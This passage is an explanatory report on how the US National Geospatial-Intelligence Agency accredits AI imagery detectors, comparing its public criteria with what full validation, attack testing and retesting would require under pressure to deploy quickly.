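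The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reviews the testing of major programmes and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size, but its legal duties stayed the same. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the smaller office might be unable to oversee critical programmes adequately.

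President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for red-team tests, on 20 January 2025. Trump then ordered a review of policies made under Biden's order, including a 2024 framework that required national-security agencies to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions. Because of that review, the framework is an unreliable guide to what agencies must do in late 2026.

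NIST kept its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning after the revocation and issued a new edition in March 2025. For models that classify or predict, the taxonomy sorts attacks into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and distinguishes them by what the attacker knows and can change. A printed patch that hides a vehicle is evasion, a backdoor planted through labels is poisoning, and an attempt to extract the training images is a privacy attack. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance. Assessors could use it to check for types of attack they had missed, but it does not specify how much recall a detector must keep under attack.

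Britain's Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936 in November 2024. It directs defence organisations to manage the risks of AI throughout a system's life and to appoint a senior officer responsible for doing so. Its directive part is binding within the ministry but not on NGA. Outsiders can read these requirements but cannot learn from them how a particular imagery model performed.

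### Public criteria compared with a full validation

The table compares NGA's public descriptions of accreditation with the evidence a validation would need. An item is "required" if NGA has publicly made that evidence a condition of accreditation, and "mentioned" if NGA has referred to the subject without publishing a test. No item qualifies as "required".

| Evidence needed | Status | What NGA has made public |
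|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | Mentioned | Use and autonomy determine the level of accreditation |
| Attack tests | Not publicly known | General aims of robustness, reliability and security compliance |
| Data provenance | Not publicly known | Criteria exist for a model card, but NGA has not published them |
| Human review | Mentioned | Separate training for developers and users |
| Retesting after updates | Not publicly known | No stated rule on new versions |

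The actual criteria may be much stricter. NGA has reason to keep attack tests secret, since a list would show an opponent what testers had not tried. It has also employed people who know the problem well. Anna Rubinstein directed test and evaluation for Project Maven before becoming the agency's first chief of responsible AI, according to USGIF's *Dr. Anna Rubinstein*. In DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly*, she said that users need to understand where AI will succeed and fail "so we know where to look for problems to emerge".

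A condition of use such as "image triage" would be too broad to test. The published outline of the four levels does not show whether a certificate limits the model to a specific sensor, resolution, region and threshold.

NGA's training programme covers part of human review. NGA held pilot classes in April and May 2024 and planned to ask everyone taking the certification to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. Such a course can explain automation bias, but only a trial with working analysts could measure how many hidden launchers they miss. Accreditation could make the problem worse if analysts defer to an accredited detector as the West Point cadets deferred to an adviser described as extensively tested.

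Updates are particularly hard to accredit because troops make some models in the field. Whitworth described a system called GAMBLER that lets troops train a model for a specific need in hours or days instead of months. A 90-day review of each model would take longer than many of the missions they are made for. NGA could instead accredit the training procedure and have that accreditation cover every model troops make with it. That would fit the agency's 2024 definition, which concerns procedures, but the procedure would have to include a test of each finished model, because two models made the same way from different images can have different blind spots.

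NGA has not said publicly whether a company must have its model accredited before the agency buys the model's detections. Taylor reported that Maxar, which agreed to supply NGA with automated object counts, was working with another company, Enabled Intelligence, on model validation. An outside validator is better than none, but Enabled Intelligence is Maxar's partner, not an independent red team.

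### How fast is too fast?

NGA's leaders want models in use quickly. The agency's director, Lt. Gen. Michele Bredenkamp, told Congress in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* (2026) that AI tools to process NGA's growing volume of data are "a national security imperative". Her deputy, Brett Markham, stressed the need to move from experiments to deployment at scale at a conference in May 2026, according to USGIF's *GEOINT Foreword 2026* (2026). A new Rapid Capabilities Office is meant to cut the time it takes to obtain new technology from years or months to weeks or days. ISS Tracker's *National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to open programs to more vendors* lists computer vision among the office's first priorities.

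The agency also faces pressure from above to deploy AI quickly. In a January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth listed testing and certification among the obstacles to doing so. He argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully behave as its developers intend.

Each month of review delays a detector that might find launchers analysts have no time to look for. A campaign that accredits models in advance is a sensible response, because the agency can then buy quickly without skipping the review. Companies also benefit, since one review could make them more competitive for several contracts.

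NGA can also test products before buying them, through no-cost agreements called bailments. Whitworth said a bailment can take as little as two weeks to set up, not counting the test itself. NGA had signed 53 since 2018, and more than a dozen had led to a contract or a research agreement. A bailment could give testers a useful early look at a model.

Officials' measures of success favour speed, but a fast detector can still miss every disguised launcher. In the same speech, Whitworth said the best way to judge the year was by how quickly the models ran, and reported that their delays had fallen by 80 percent.

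The case for longer reviews depends on what testers can do in 90 days. They could measure recall on ordinary images, since four people could search the 456,000 tiles of the earlier example in about four weeks. They could probably also photograph some of their own disguised vehicles from orbit, if the weather was good enough.

Rare targets are harder to test. If satellites photograph a new launcher ten times a year, a 90-day review will yield two or three new images of it. New images would also cover only one season. Archived images can cover the other seasons, but they can't include a disguise that an opponent first uses next year.

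Testing against determined opponents is harder still, because Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Suppose 15 companies enter the campaign and NGA has a red team of six. Over 13 weeks, the team has about five person-weeks for each model. If it finds a weakness in the last week, there is no time for the developer to fix it or for the team to attack the corrected version.

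NGA could reconcile the two demands by limiting a model's use at first. After 90 days, it might let the model rank images only at sites where analysts also check a random share of the images ranked low. It would allow less human checking only after the attack tests and a trial with analysts. The four accreditation levels could support this approach because they already depend on a model's use and autonomy, but NGA has not said publicly how much evidence it requires for each level.
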